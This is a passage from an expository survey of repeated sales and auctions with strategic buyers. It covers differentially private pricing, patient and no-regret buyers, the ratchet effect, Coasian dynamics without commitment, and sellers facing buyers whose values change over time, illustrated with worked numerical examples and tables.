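- On most days, it charges the price with the highest noisy total.
- With probability α, it charges a price picked at random from the grid.

The random prices make bidders lose money on large lies. If a bid is more than 2α away from the bidder's value, a random price may fall between the two, and the bidder then misses a good purchase or makes a bad one. The average loss is at least α³/2. With enough noise, one bid changes the probability of any later outcome by a factor of at most about 1 + ε, so the bidder's total later gain from the lie is at most 2ετ. If ε = α³/(4τ), this gain is at most α³/2, so the lie can't be profitable. With α = 0.1 and τ = 100, for example, the bidder loses at least 0.0005 on average from a large lie and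 later gains at most 0.0005.

Adding enough separate noise to every day's total to hide each bid would drown out the information. Huang and colleagues instead add noise to totals for blocks of days and combine the blocks. The total for the first 14 days, for example, combines the blocks for days 1–8, 9–12 and 13–14. Each bid enters only about log₂ T blocks, so hiding it takes much less noise.

Ordinary differential privacy compares two records that differ in a single bid. That isn't quite enough here, because a bidder who changes today's bid may see different prices tomorrow and change later bids too. Huang and colleagues solve this by assuming that bidders see only the outcomes of their own rounds. Today's bid can then affect the future only through the noisy totals and what the bidder remembers. The expected gain from any plan the bidder might follow from tomorrow on is almost the same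 whatever they bid today.

The seller's loss, compared with the best fixed price for the true values, is of order τ^(1/4)·T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The rate is essentially the same if the seller sees only acceptances and refusals. The bidders can be fully patient as long as τ grows more slowly than T. Otherwise, they must be impatient, and 1/(1 − γ) replaces τ.

Huang and colleagues point out that one of these two conditions is necessary, by Amin and colleagues' theorem. Suppose a fully patient bidder appears in a tenth of the rounds and everyone else has a value of zero. The seller then faces a single buyer for T/10 rounds and, by the earlier bound, can lose at least T/(10e), about 3.7% of T.

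With several bidders a day, a bid also affects who else wins that day, and the others may react later. Huang and colleagues also add noise to each day's auction, but this works only if the seller has at least about √n/α³ copies to sell, where n is the number of bidders a day, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For α = 0.1, that is more copies than bidders unless n is at least a million.

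### Auctions that still need impatient bidders

The algorithm in *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* learns each bidder's fixed value from that bidder's own responses. Competition makes this harder, because a bidder who doesn't know what rivals will do can't predict the result of a bid. The algorithm therefore deals with one bidder at a time and gives all the others a reserve of 1/(1 − γ₀), where γ₀ is an upper limit on the bidders' discount factors. With γ₀ = 0.99, this reserve is 100, the most that an endless supply of the good could be worth to any of them.

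The seller takes turns with the bidders, using a version of PRRFES on each, and drops a bidder once their value is clearly not the highest. The loss compared with the highest value is of order log log T. The bidders may have different discount factors, but the seller must know an upper bound γ₀ < 1 on all of them. The seller doesn't discount.

Golrezaei and colleagues model a bidder's value as a weighted sum of the item's visible features, as in LEAP's setting, but they add random noise and let the weights differ between bidders. Other people's bids then reveal little about a bidder's weights, so the seller has to learn from the bidder's own behaviour. The seller updates its estimates only between episodes, each twice as long as the last. It also ignores the size of the bids and uses only who won, so a lie affects its estimates only if it changes the winner or leaves the item unsold.

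As with the delayed search, this works only because the bidders discount the future and the seller doesn't. If the seller knows the noise distribution, the loss from strategic bidding is proportional to log² T/log²(1/γ). This is roughly T_γ²·log² T, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes that loss about 100 times larger. If the seller also has to learn the noise distribution, the total loss is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

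The table leaves out logarithmic factors, except in the last two rows, and the dependence on patience and the number of bidders:

| Method | What a bidder's reserve depends on | Patience allowed | Loss grows at most like | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reserves | The other bidders' bids | Full | √T | Best auction for a known distribution |
| Noisy totals | All bids, with noise | Full, if each bidder appears in a vanishing share of rounds | T^(3/4) | Best fixed price |
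| One bidder at a time | The bidder's own answers | γ at most a known limit below 1 | log log T | Highest value |
| Doubling episodes, known noise | The bidder's own wins and losses | γ below 1 | log² T | Best reserves for known weights |

### Buyers who wait and then leave

*Online Pricing with Strategic and Patient Buyers* (Feldman, Koren and colleagues, 2016) defines patience differently, as the ability to wait a limited number of rounds before buying. A new buyer, who wants one unit, arrives in each of T rounds. The seller posts prices far enough ahead for each buyer to see every price in the rounds they can wait. They buy at the lowest of those prices if it is below their value, and never return.

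These buyers cannot change the prices they face. They can still cost the seller money by waiting for a price cut, but only if one is coming within their window. The seller can limit this loss by rarely changing its price.

Suppose no buyer waits more than w rounds, and the seller chooses from a short list of prices and keeps each choice for B rounds. Each price change affects at most about w buyers, and the seller loses at most 1 on each, so the loss from waiting is at most about w·T/B over T rounds. Longer blocks reduce this loss but slow learning. With only T/B choices, a standard bandit algorithm loses order √(T·B). The two losses balance when B is about w^(2/3)·T^(1/3), which makes both of order w^(1/3)·T^(2/3). For a million rounds and a window of 10, the seller would change its price at most once every 460 rounds or so, and each loss would be roughly 21,500, or about 2% of T.

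Feldman and colleagues proved that a seller can keep the loss against the best fixed price to order T^(2/3), and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Their method gives only T^(3/4) if the seller can charge any price between 0 and 1. *Bandits with Movement Costs and Adaptive Pricing* (Koren, Livni and Mansour, 2017) reduced this to w^(1/3)·T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, where w is the length of the buyers' window. Its algorithm makes small price changes often and large ones rarely, because a buyer who waits for a cut of 0.01 costs the seller only 0.01. For a fixed window, this is essentially the best possible rate even against buyers who can't wait at all. If the window grows to the length of the game, however, the bound becomes T and guarantees nothing.

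The seller can sometimes earn more from such buyers by varying the price than by fixing it. Suppose half of them value the good at 1 and must buy at once, while the other half value it at 0.4 and can wait one round. The best fixed price is 1, which earns an average of 0.5 per buyer. If the seller instead offers each buyer a price of 1 and then 0.4, the first group pays 1 and the second waits and pays 0.4, for an average of 0.7.

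*Learning Revenue Maximization using Posted Prices for Stochastic Strategic Patient Buyers* (Mashiah, Attias and Mansour, 2022) measures the seller's loss against the best non-randomised price sequence. Each buyer's value and patience come from an unknown joint distribution, and each buyer deals with the seller once, for at most w rounds. Over T buyers, the loss is of order √(w·T), apart from logarithmic factors. Randomised sequences can earn more, and the loss against the best of them is of order w^(4/3)·T^(2/3). If patience and value are independent and the values meet a standard condition, no sequence earns more than a single fixed price. This resembles Stokey's result that a seller gains nothing by cutting its price later.

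### A buyer who learns by trial and error

So far the buyers have known the seller's algorithm. Search engines rarely publish how they set reserve prices, so an advertiser may have to learn from experience what to bid. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a buyer who does this with a standard algorithm such as EXP3. It cites evidence that most bidders on Microsoft's search engine Bing behave consistently with no-regret learning. The buyer draws a new value each round and, for each value, keeps a separate record of how well each bid has done. EXP3 is "mean-based", which means it almost always picks a bid whose average result so far is close to the best.

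In the paper's main example, the buyer's value for the good is 1/4 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The average value is 1/2, and the best fixed price earns the seller 1/4 per round. Suppose the game lasts 1,200 rounds and the buyer can bid either 0, which gets nothing and pays nothing, or 1. A bid of 1 gets the good for free in the first 600 rounds and at a price of 1 after that.

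| Buyer's value | Gain per round while free | Loss per round at a price of 1 | Record of bidding 1 reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | After round 800 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | After round 1,200 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

The buyer keeps bidding 1 as long as bidding 1 has a better record than bidding 0, even while it loses money in every round. From round 601 to round 800 it buys whatever its value is, and pays 200. In the last 400 rounds it buys only when its value is 1/2 or 1, and pays about another 200. The seller collects about 400, compared with 300 from the best fixed price. The seller's strategic regret, as defined in the first section, is therefore about −100, although the buyer gives every round equal weight.

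With more possible bids, the seller can time the free and expensive periods so that the buyer keeps almost no surplus at any value. The seller's revenue then approaches 600, the full value of the goods. The same auction works for every distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need to know the distribution. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to several mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution.

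This depends on the buyer not anticipating the price rise. A strategic buyer who knew the plan would take the 600 free units and then stop, except perhaps when the value was 1 and they were indifferent to buying. The seller would earn little or nothing.

The seller can gain even from a learner who never bids above their value. Suppose a bid of 1/2 always gets the good for 1/2, while a bid of 1/4 gets nothing for 400 rounds and then gets the good for 1/4. When the buyer's value is 1, they should switch to the lower bid after round 400. But the learner keeps bidding 1/2, because that bid has the better record until the last round. The seller earns 350, still more than the 300 from the best fixed price. In general, Braverman and colleagues find that the seller's best plan against such buyers is a pay-your-bid auction with a minimum price that falls over time.

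### Learning rules that resist the seller

In the free-then-expensive example, the buyer stops bidding 1 after round 800 when their value is 1/4, but keeps losing money when it is 1/2. They would have done better at 1/2 by bidding as they did at 1/4. Braverman and colleagues therefore designed a learning algorithm that also has low regret compared with acting as if the value were lower. This makes the buyer's average purchases and payments approximately incentive compatible, as in the single sale, so the seller can earn at most slightly more than by charging the Myerson price.

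*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) shows that any no-regret algorithm resists the seller if it learns how to divide the buyer's values among the possible bids, with higher values getting higher bids. The buyer describes each division by the probability that their value falls in each part. For example, if values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the buyer bids 0 below 0.4, 1/2 between 0.4 and 0.9, and 1 above 0.9, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. After each round, the algorithm receives the gradient of the buyer's expected gain, which measures how much a small change in each probability would affect that gain.

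Posted prices show why this works. Suppose the buyer buys whenever their value is at least some cutoff c, which happens with probability q, and the seller charges r. A slight increase in q adds purchases at a value of c, so the gradient is c − r. The seller's expected revenue is

r·q = c·q + (r − c)·q.

The first term is what a fixed price of c would earn from a truthful buyer, which is at most what the Myerson price earns. The second is the algorithm's loss when it multiplies the gradient by q. Never buying would make this loss zero in every round, so a no-regret algorithm's total loss is at most its regret. The seller's total revenue is therefore at most T times the Myerson revenue plus the algorithm's regret.

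Giving units away no longer helps the seller much. While the good is free, the cutoff falls towards zero, and a buyer with a value near zero gains almost nothing from another free unit. The algorithm therefore accumulates little gain from buying and soon stops buying once the price jumps to 1.

Zhao proves a similar bound for several bidders, even if the seller changes the type of auction every round. In each auction, a higher bid must never reduce the chance of winning, and a bid of zero must cost nothing. With n bidders and K possible bids above zero, one standard algorithm keeps the seller's revenue within order n·√(T·log K) of T times what Myerson's best auction earns. To use it, bidders must know the distribution of their own values and see each auction's rules and bids afterwards.

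## What happens when the seller cannot commit to a pricing rule?

So far the seller has announced its pricing rule in advance and kept to it. Many sellers can't make such a promise, or can't get buyers to believe it. In the hundred-round game with possible values of 0.4 and 0.8, the ten-round test at 0.44 worked because the seller promised never to charge more than 0.44 after an acceptance. But only a buyer with a value of 0.8 accepts 0.44, so without a binding promise the seller would charge 0.8 from the next round on. A buyer who expects this refuses 0.44, so the seller learns nothing about the buyer's value.

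Economists call this the ratchet effect. The name comes from economic planning, where a factory that beats its target this year gets a higher one next year, so it has a reason to hold back. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole analysed it in 1985. The Laffont and Tirole result discussed earlier assumes a regulator who can commit, but they also studied one who rewrites the firm's contract after the first period. In that case, if the firm's efficiency can lie anywhere in a range, no first-period contract gets every firm to reveal it.

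Asking the buyer for their value doesn't help either, since the seller can't promise not to use the answer.

### Predicting what the seller will do

Without an announced rule, the buyer has to work out which prices the seller will want to charge later. The standard tool for this is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It specifies a strategy for each side and, after every possible history, the seller's belief about the buyer's value. It has to meet two conditions:

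- After every history, even one that should never occur, each side does the best it can from then on, given the other's strategy and the seller's belief.
- The seller updates its belief by Bayes' rule whenever the buyer gives an answer that the equilibrium allows for. After an answer that no buyer should have given, the seller may believe anything.

The first condition rules out empty promises, because a buyer will expect only prices that the seller will want to charge when the time comes.

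In any equilibrium without commitment, the seller's strategy is still a rule that turns the buyer's past answers into prices, and the buyer still responds optimally to it. The earlier lower bounds on the seller's loss therefore still hold. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* uses a similar reduction to a single sale to show that, if both sides are equally patient, a seller without commitment never earns more on average than it would by charging the Myerson price.

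A seller who cannot commit can earn less, as a two-day version of the fishmonger's problem shows. Buyers' values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and neither side discounts. With commitment, the seller charges 1/2 on both days and earns a total of 0.5 on average. Without it, the seller would take a first-day refusal of 1/2 as a sign that the value is below 1/2, and would cut the price to 1/4. But a buyer with a value of 0.6 would then gain 0.35 by waiting and only 0.2 by buying at 1/2 on both days. At these prices, every buyer with a value below 3/4 would refuse to buy on the first day.

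In equilibrium, the seller opens at 0.3, and only buyers with values above 0.6 accept. The seller therefore charges 0.6 on the second day after an acceptance. After a refusal, the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.6, so the best price is still 0.3. A buyer with a value of exactly 0.6 gains 0.3 in total whether they accept or refuse the first offer. The seller earns 0.45 on average over the two days. If the seller opened at 0.5 instead, nobody would buy on the first day.

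Devanur, Peres and Sivan proved that with three or more days, there is no equilibrium in which the buyer accepts whenever their value is above some cutoff and the seller sets prices without randomising. If a buyer whose value is exactly at the cutoff accepts, they gain only from that day's purchase, because the seller never charges less than the cutoff afterwards. If they refuse, they can get at least as good a price the next day and another price below the cutoff the day after. They therefore do better by refusing, but a buyer at the cutoff should be indifferent between the two.

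### The lowest price until almost the end

*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1987) studies a longer game with a finite number of rounds, in which the buyer has one of two possible values and both sides discount at the same rate. If both are patient enough, the seller charges the lower value in all but the last few rounds.

In the hundred-round game, suppose the seller charges a price p above 0.4 and only buyers with a value of 0.8 accept. Accepting reveals the buyer's value, so the seller charges 0.8 from then on. The buyer gains 0.8 − p, which is less than 0.4, and nothing afterward. If the same buyer refuses, the seller infers a value of 0.4 and charges 0.4, so the buyer gains 0.4 in every remaining round. Refusing is therefore better if at least one round remains.

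Only near the end can high-value buyers accept just some of the time, so that a refusal leaves the seller unsure of the value and willing to keep the price high. If the value is 0.8 with probability 3/4, a seller with commitment would charge 0.8 throughout and earn 60 on average. Working backwards from the last round, a seller without commitment charges 0.4 in at least the first 98 rounds and earns 40.2.

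If the buyer discounts, refusing is better when the later rounds together count for at least as much as the current one. In a game that never ends, this means γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 1/2. A buyer with a discount factor of 1/2 is very impatient compared with the buyers in earlier sections, so the ratchet effect doesn't need a particularly patient buyer.

Schmidt's *Commitment Through Incomplete Information in a Simple Repeated Bargaining Game* (1993) reverses the roles, giving the seller private information about its costs. It allows any number of possible costs and requires only that the seller's discount factor be above 1/2. The seller can credibly threaten to refuse any price below its highest possible cost until almost the end. In repeated pricing, the buyer can credibly refuse to pay more than the lowest possible value, so the price is close to zero when that value is. For values between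 0 and 1, Devanur, Peres and Sivan compare the resulting revenue, which stops growing as rounds are added, to the T/4 that a committed seller would earn over T rounds from evenly spread values.

### What if the seller promises never to raise the price?

Devanur, Peres and Sivan consider a seller who can promise not to raise its price after a purchase but can't promise not to lower it after a refusal. This partial promise may be easier to keep. They give the example of phone and internet companies, whose one- and two-year contracts guarantee that the price won't go up.

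The promise removes the danger of accepting, but the buyer may still wait for a lower price. With evenly spread values and no discounting, the seller's revenue grows like √(T/2). Over 1,000 rounds, the seller earns about 21, compared with 250 under full commitment. Its first price is only about 0.04, yet only buyers with values above about 0.98 accept immediately, because the others expect the price to fall further.

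The same thing happens with a durable good if the seller can't commit to the constant price in Stokey's theorem. After selling to the buyers with the highest values, the seller will want to cut the price for those who remain, so buyers wait. In what is now called the Coase conjecture, Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that if the seller can change its price very quickly, buyers lose almost nothing by waiting, and the price falls almost at once to the lowest price the seller will accept.

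*Simple Mechanisms and Behavioral Agents* (Pountourakis, 2017) points out that the Coase conjecture concerns a good the buyer purchases only once. That buyer leaves after accepting, so they don't care what the acceptance reveals. In a repeated sale, an acceptance also affects the price of every later unit. The buyer therefore has two reasons to refuse: to bring the price down and to keep it from going up.

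If the seller promises never to raise the price, only the first reason remains. Devanur, Peres and Sivan show that in a game that never ends, with a common discount factor γ, any cutoff equilibrium of the durable-good game carries over to the repeated sale with this promise. Revenue and surplus are 1/(1 − γ) times as large, because accepting once means buying at the same price forever. Hart and Tirole found a similar connection for long-term contracts that the parties can renegotiate. Under such a contract, the buyer can hold the seller to the agreed price, but both sides will accept a price cut that leads to a sale.

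For evenly spread values, the equilibrium that fits Coase's conjecture has an opening price of √(1 − γ)/(1 + √(1 − γ)). After each refusal the seller lowers the price by the same percentage. The table compares its revenue with that of a seller who commits to charging 1/2:

| Common discount factor | Opening price | Revenue with the promise | Revenue with full commitment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
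| 0.9 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 4.5 | 25 | 18% |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 15 | 250 | 6% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 50 | 2,500 | 2% |

Other equilibria are much better for the seller. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere proved in 1989 that as the discount factor approaches 1, the durable-good seller can earn almost any profit between zero and what it would earn at the Myerson price. In their best equilibria, the price starts near the Myerson price and falls very slowly. If the seller cuts the price faster, buyers conclude that it will behave as Coase predicted, and they wait for very low prices. Fear of losing its reputation keeps the seller from cutting the price faster, much as commitment would.

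### Giving the good away in every round

Without even a partial promise, the seller may earn nothing at all. Suppose the game never ends, values range from 0 to 1, and both sides have the same discount factor γ of at least 1/2. Then there is an equilibrium in which the seller charges zero in every round. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, set out the strategies and credit the equilibrium to Devanur, Peres and Sivan:

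- The seller charges 0 as long as the buyer has never paid a positive price or refused a free unit. Otherwise, it charges 1 forever.
- The buyer takes free units and refuses every positive price. If the seller has switched to charging 1, the buyer answers truthfully.
- If the buyer ever pays a positive price or refuses a free unit, the seller concludes that the value is 1.

The seller can't gain by charging a positive price, because the buyer refuses it whatever their value, and the seller earns nothing in that round. Since every buyer would have refused, the seller also learns nothing about this buyer's value and starts the next round in the same position.

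The buyer can't gain by paying either. Accepting a price p yields v − p now and nothing later, because the seller will charge 1 from then on. Refusing yields nothing now but a free unit in every later round, which is worth

v·γ/(1 − γ).

The later free units are worth at least v if γ ≥ 1/2, so the buyer does better to refuse any positive price. With γ = 0.9, a buyer with a value of 0.8 who accepted a price of 0.01 would gain 0.79 and lose free units worth 7.2. With γ = 0.4, the later free units would be worth two thirds of v. A buyer with a value of 0.9 would then accept any price below 0.3, and the seller would no longer give the good away.

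Refusing a free unit is also a mistake for the buyer, because it has the same consequence as paying. Once the seller believes that the value is 1, its best choice is to charge 1. If the lowest possible value is above zero, there is a similar equilibrium in which the seller charges that value forever.

The equilibrium depends on the seller holding an extreme belief. If a buyer pays 0.01 even once, the seller concludes that the buyer's value is 1 and keeps believing it however many times the buyer later refuses. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this belief because the buyer never pays in equilibrium. A seller who drew a milder conclusion might charge less afterwards, and some buyers might then be willing to pay.

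### One buyer or several?

Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Repeated Sales with Multiple Strategic Buyers*, found that with one buyer almost any revenue is possible in equilibrium. But they argue that the give-away equilibrium, which they call a market failure, is the most natural because it is the only one that meets three further requirements. The buyer must use a cutoff on their value to decide whether to buy, both sides' strategies must depend only on the seller's current belief about that value, and the seller must never charge a price outside the range of values it still considers possible.

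Competition between buyers changes this. Suppose several buyers want one unit in each round, and the seller must charge them all the same price. Immorlica and colleagues construct an equilibrium that meets their requirements and in which the seller earns a constant fraction of what the best auction with commitment would earn. As in an ascending auction, prices start low and rise over many rounds as buyers drop out. The seller then keeps selling to those with high values.

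Coase's reasoning also predicts that a seller with only one unit benefits from having several buyers. Competition would earn the seller roughly the revenue of a second-price auction, which is usually well above zero. If the seller has enough units for everyone, the same reasoning predicts a price of almost zero, since no buyer has to outbid another. *Repeated Sales with Multiple Strategic Buyers* shows, however, that in repeated sales the seller can still earn a constant fraction of the revenue possible with commitment, as long as all buyers face the same price.

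If the seller can charge each buyer a different price, though, it again earns almost nothing in any equilibrium with a sufficiently natural structure. Personal prices worked well in the previous section because the seller had committed to setting each buyer's price from the other buyers' answers. Without that commitment, the seller will use the buyer's own answers too. A common price limits how much the seller can gain from what one buyer reveals, so buyers are more willing to accept.

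### A mixture of truthful and strategic buyers

All these results assume that the seller knows the buyer is strategic. Patel and colleagues study a seller who can't tell whether the buyer is strategic or truthful (they call truthful buyers "naive"). A strategic buyer who refuses a price can then pass for a truthful buyer with a low value.

Their first model has two rounds, evenly spread values and no discounting. If all buyers are truthful, the seller earns 0.571 on average, more than the 0.5 from a constant price of 1/2. If all are strategic, it earns 0.45, as in the two-day example. In between, the seller's best strategy changes abruptly when about 63% of buyers are strategic:

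| Share of strategic buyers | First price | Strategic buyers accept if their value is above | Price after acceptance | Price after refusal | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | – | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.571 |
| Just below 63% | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.436 |
| Just above 63% | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 or 0.30 | 0.436 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.450 |

Below 63%, the seller sets its first price for truthful buyers and lowers it after a refusal. Above 63%, it starts with a price low enough for many strategic buyers to accept and raises it afterwards. It also has to randomise its price after a refusal. At 0.24 it can sell to some of the truthful buyers who refused 0.27, while at 0.30 it sells only to strategic buyers. These two prices earn the same amount, and both earn more than any price in between.

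Revenue is lowest at the switch, so a seller facing only strategic buyers would earn less if some of them became truthful. When all buyers are strategic, they accept a price if their value is at least twice the price. When 63% are strategic, those buyers accept only if their value is at least 2.26 times the price. A refusal is then stronger evidence of a low value, because truthful buyers with low values refuse too. The seller therefore charges less after a refusal, which makes refusing more attractive to strategic buyers.

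Truthful buyers still pay slightly more on average than strategic ones. Just above the switch, the averages are 0.439 and 0.434. Both are below the 0.45 that the seller would earn if everyone were strategic, because the presence of truthful buyers lowers everyone's prices.

Patel and colleagues prove that this also happens when values are not evenly spread. If the revenue curve is strictly concave with a single peak, revenue rises with the share of strategic buyers once that share is close enough to 100%. This happens because the seller cannot commit. In the same two-round model with commitment, adding strategic buyers never raises revenue.

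### Why truthful buyers end the give-away

In a game that never ends, even a few truthful buyers eliminate the give-away equilibrium. Suppose 1% of buyers are truthful and half of those have values above 0.5. A seller who charged 0.5 forever would sell to that half in every round, whatever the strategic buyers did. The seller would earn some revenue, so charging zero forever can't be its best choice.

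Patel and colleagues give an example of what can replace it. The buyer's value is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.5 or 1, with values scaled so that the highest is 1. The discount factor is 2/3, and almost all buyers are strategic. The seller first offers a price of 0.1. If the buyer accepts, the price is 0.5 from then on, and if the buyer refuses, it is 0.05.

A strategic buyer with a value of 1 gains the same by accepting (0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.9) as by refusing (2 × 0.95 = 1.9), and accepts. A buyer with a value of 0.5 gains more by refusing. The seller earns 0.43 on average, well below the 1.0 it would earn with commitment but almost three times the 0.15 it would earn by charging 0.05 forever.

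After an acceptance, the seller knows that a strategic buyer's value is 1 but still charges only 0.5. A truthful buyer who accepted 0.1 could have a value of 0.5 or 1. If the seller tried a price of 1, a strategic buyer would refuse, looking like a truthful buyer with a value of 0.5, and the price would fall to 0.5 anyway. This limit on later prices makes a high-value buyer willing to accept in the first round.

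The equilibrium still exists, with small changes, when there are no truthful buyers. In that case it fails Immorlica and colleagues' third requirement, because the seller charges 0.5 while certain that the value is 1. Patel and colleagues suggest dropping that requirement and looking instead for equilibria that would also exist with a few truthful buyers, which would rule out the give-away equilibrium.

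### How much revenue is guaranteed?

Patel and colleagues' general result covers equilibria in which strategic buyers use a cutoff and which have two further properties. Both apply after any history that a truthful buyer could have produced:

- The seller's price lies between the lowest and highest values that a truthful buyer could still have.
- The seller's expected revenue from then on is at least what it would earn by selling at that lowest value in every round.

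The first property protects the buyer. Suppose the seller charges slightly more than some price p and, after a refusal, charges p. A truthful buyer who refuses the first price and accepts the second must have a value close to p, so later prices have to stay close to p. A strategic buyer with value v who accepts p can therefore expect a total gain of about (v − p)/(1 − γ). Refusing p gains the buyer at most v·γ/(1 − γ), the value of getting every later unit free, so the buyer accepts if v is above about p/(1 − γ).

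The second property then ensures that the seller earns at least about p in every later round. Its expected revenue over the whole game is at least

p·γ/(1 − γ) · Pr(v ≥ p/(1 − γ)), for any price p that is a possible value.

This bound holds however rare truthful buyers are, and even if their values tend to be higher or lower than those of strategic buyers. But it only applies to equilibria that have both properties, so it doesn't rule out lower revenue in other equilibria. Patel and colleagues call the properties mild and show that their three-value example has them, but they don't prove that such an equilibrium exists for every distribution.

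The guarantee also becomes weak as the two sides become more patient. If values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best choice of p is (1 − γ)·p_M, where p_M is the Myerson price. The bound is then

γ·p_M·Pr(v ≥ p_M),

which is less than a committed seller earns in a single round. As a share of what a committed seller earns from strategic buyers over the whole game, it is γ(1 − γ), or 25% for γ = 0.5, 9% for γ = 0.9 and 1% for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.99 and evenly spread values, the seller is sure of about 0.25 in total, compared with 25 under commitment.

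## Is the impossibility special to pricing and to values that never change?

A patient buyer whose value never changes knows from the start what every later unit is worth, and the seller doesn't. The seller therefore loses a fixed share of the possible revenue, even with full commitment. If the value changes from round to round, the buyer has less private information. A seller who can commit and knows the distribution of values can then collect almost everything the goods are worth.

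### Charging before the buyer knows the value

*Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees* (Ashlagi, Daskalakis and Haghpanah, 2016) gives the example of an executive who may need a flight next week, depending on a client. Today, the airline and the executive know only how likely each possible value of the ticket is. The airline can collect the full average value by offering the ticket now at that price, which an executive who cares only about average gains will accept. If the airline waits until next week, the executive will know the value, and the airline can do no better than charge the Myerson price.

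The same idea works in repeated pricing. Suppose the buyer draws a new value each round, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and learns it only when the round begins. There are 1,000 rounds and no discounting. The seller charges 499.5 in the first round. If the buyer accepts, all later units are free, and if the buyer refuses, the price is 1 from then on. The 999 later units are worth 499.5 in total on average, so the buyer accepts whatever the first value is. The seller earns 499.5, compared with an average of 250 from charging 1/2 in every round.

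This is the "big deal" from earlier, which earned only 250 when the value was fixed, because half the buyers refused it. Patel and colleagues attribute the difference to the sum of future values being much easier to predict when the buyer draws a new value each period. In this example, the sum is then within 18 of 500 about 95% of the time. With a fixed value, it can be anything from 0 to 1,000, and only the buyer knows what it is.

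Here the seller benefits from the buyer's patience. A truthful buyer would refuse to pay 499.5 for one unit, and the seller would earn nothing. *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior* (2018) gives a mechanism that offers some protection against this. It earns about 90% of the goods' full value from a buyer who plans ahead and still earns about 5% of the Myerson revenue from one who doesn't.

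### Can the seller avoid large advance fees?

The buyer who pays 499.5 in advance loses money about half the time. A fee of 470 would reduce that to about one time in 2,000, and the seller would still collect 94% of the average total value. But the buyer would have to pay for hundreds of units before seeing them. Ashlagi and colleagues mention a 2011 European law that lets online shoppers return goods, and *Dynamic Mechanisms with Martingale Utilities* notes that advertisers expect to inspect a slot before buying it.

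Even a seller who is not allowed to charge more than the buyer's value in any round can gain by linking rounds. Ashlagi and colleagues describe a two-good example by Papadimitriou and colleagues. In one version, the buyer's value for the first good is between 1 and 10, and the value for the second is between 1 and about 22,000. Both values follow equal-revenue distributions, so a seller who prices the goods separately earns an average of 1 from each.

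Suppose the seller instead asks for a bid b on the first good, charges b for it, and promises the second good free with probability b/11. The second good is worth 11 on average, so the promise is worth b. Bidding higher therefore costs the buyer nothing overall, so they have no reason to bid below their value. The seller earns the average value of the first good, about 3.3, instead of 2.

With more rounds, the seller can spread the equivalent of an entrance fee over the early ones. Buyers then gain almost nothing at first and more later, which *Dynamic Mechanisms with Martingale Utilities* describes as unappealing. The paper proposes an auction in which the buyer's expected gain from the next item equals the gain from the present one. Under these restrictions, the seller's loss compared with the full value of the goods is nearly as small as possible.

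The seller needs a long enough memory to beat the Myerson price. Ashlagi and colleagues show that in an endless game with discounting, a seller can't beat it with a rule that stays the same every round and uses only the current report and the one before it.

### When today's value helps predict tomorrow's

Many buyers' values change over time but still depend on their earlier values. Suppose a buyer's first value is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. Before each later round, the value stays the same with probability q and is otherwise redrawn from the same distribution. The game lasts 100 rounds without discounting, and both sides know q.

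A buyer who starts at 0.8 expects to value the goods more than one who starts at 0.4, but the difference shrinks by a factor of q each round. Over the whole game it adds up to

0.4·(1 + q + q² + … + q^99).

The seller can set the opening price at the total value a buyer who starts at 0.4 expects from all 100 units, and then give the later units away. Every buyer accepts, and those who start at 0.8 keep the difference between their expected value and the price as an information rent. Together, the 100 units are worth 60 on average.

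| Chance of a new draw each round | Sum in brackets | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 59.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 58.0 |
| 1% | 63.4 | 47.3 |
| 0.1% | 95.2 | 41.0 |
| 0% | 100 | 40.0 |

The sum in brackets has the same form as the buyer's effective horizon T_γ, with q in place of γ. It measures how long the first value helps predict later ones. For any fixed q below 1, the sum stops growing as the game gets longer, so the seller's loss per round tends to zero. With a 1% chance of a new draw each round, the seller loses about 20 over 10,000 rounds, out of a possible 6,000. At q = 1, the sum equals the number of rounds, and the seller earns no more than it would by charging 0.4 every round.

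Battaglini (2005), in *Long-Term Contracting with Markovian Consumers*, explains when a seller should hold back sales to reduce this rent. The customer's value is either high (H) or low (L), and the chances for the next value depend only on the current one. Selling less to a customer whose value has been low in all t rounds so far makes it less attractive for a high-value customer to imitate them. It also gives up sales. The rent saved, relative to the sales lost, is proportional to

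[(Pr(H after H) − Pr(H after L)) / Pr(L after L)]^(t−1).

If values never change, this ratio is always 1, so the seller holds back the same amount in every round. If values can change, however persistent they are, the ratio shrinks towards zero and the seller eventually supplies the efficient quantity. If each value has a 90% chance of lasting another round, the ratio falls to a tenth of its starting level after about 20 rounds. If the chance is 99%, this takes about 227 rounds. In the example in the table, holding back never saves the seller more in rent than it loses in sales, so no pricing rule earns more than the opening price.

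*Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Pavan, Segal and Toikka, 2014) extends this reasoning to values that can lie anywhere in a range. It defines an impulse response, which measures how much a small change in the first value affects a later one. Holding back sales in a later round is worthwhile only if the first value still affects the value in that round.

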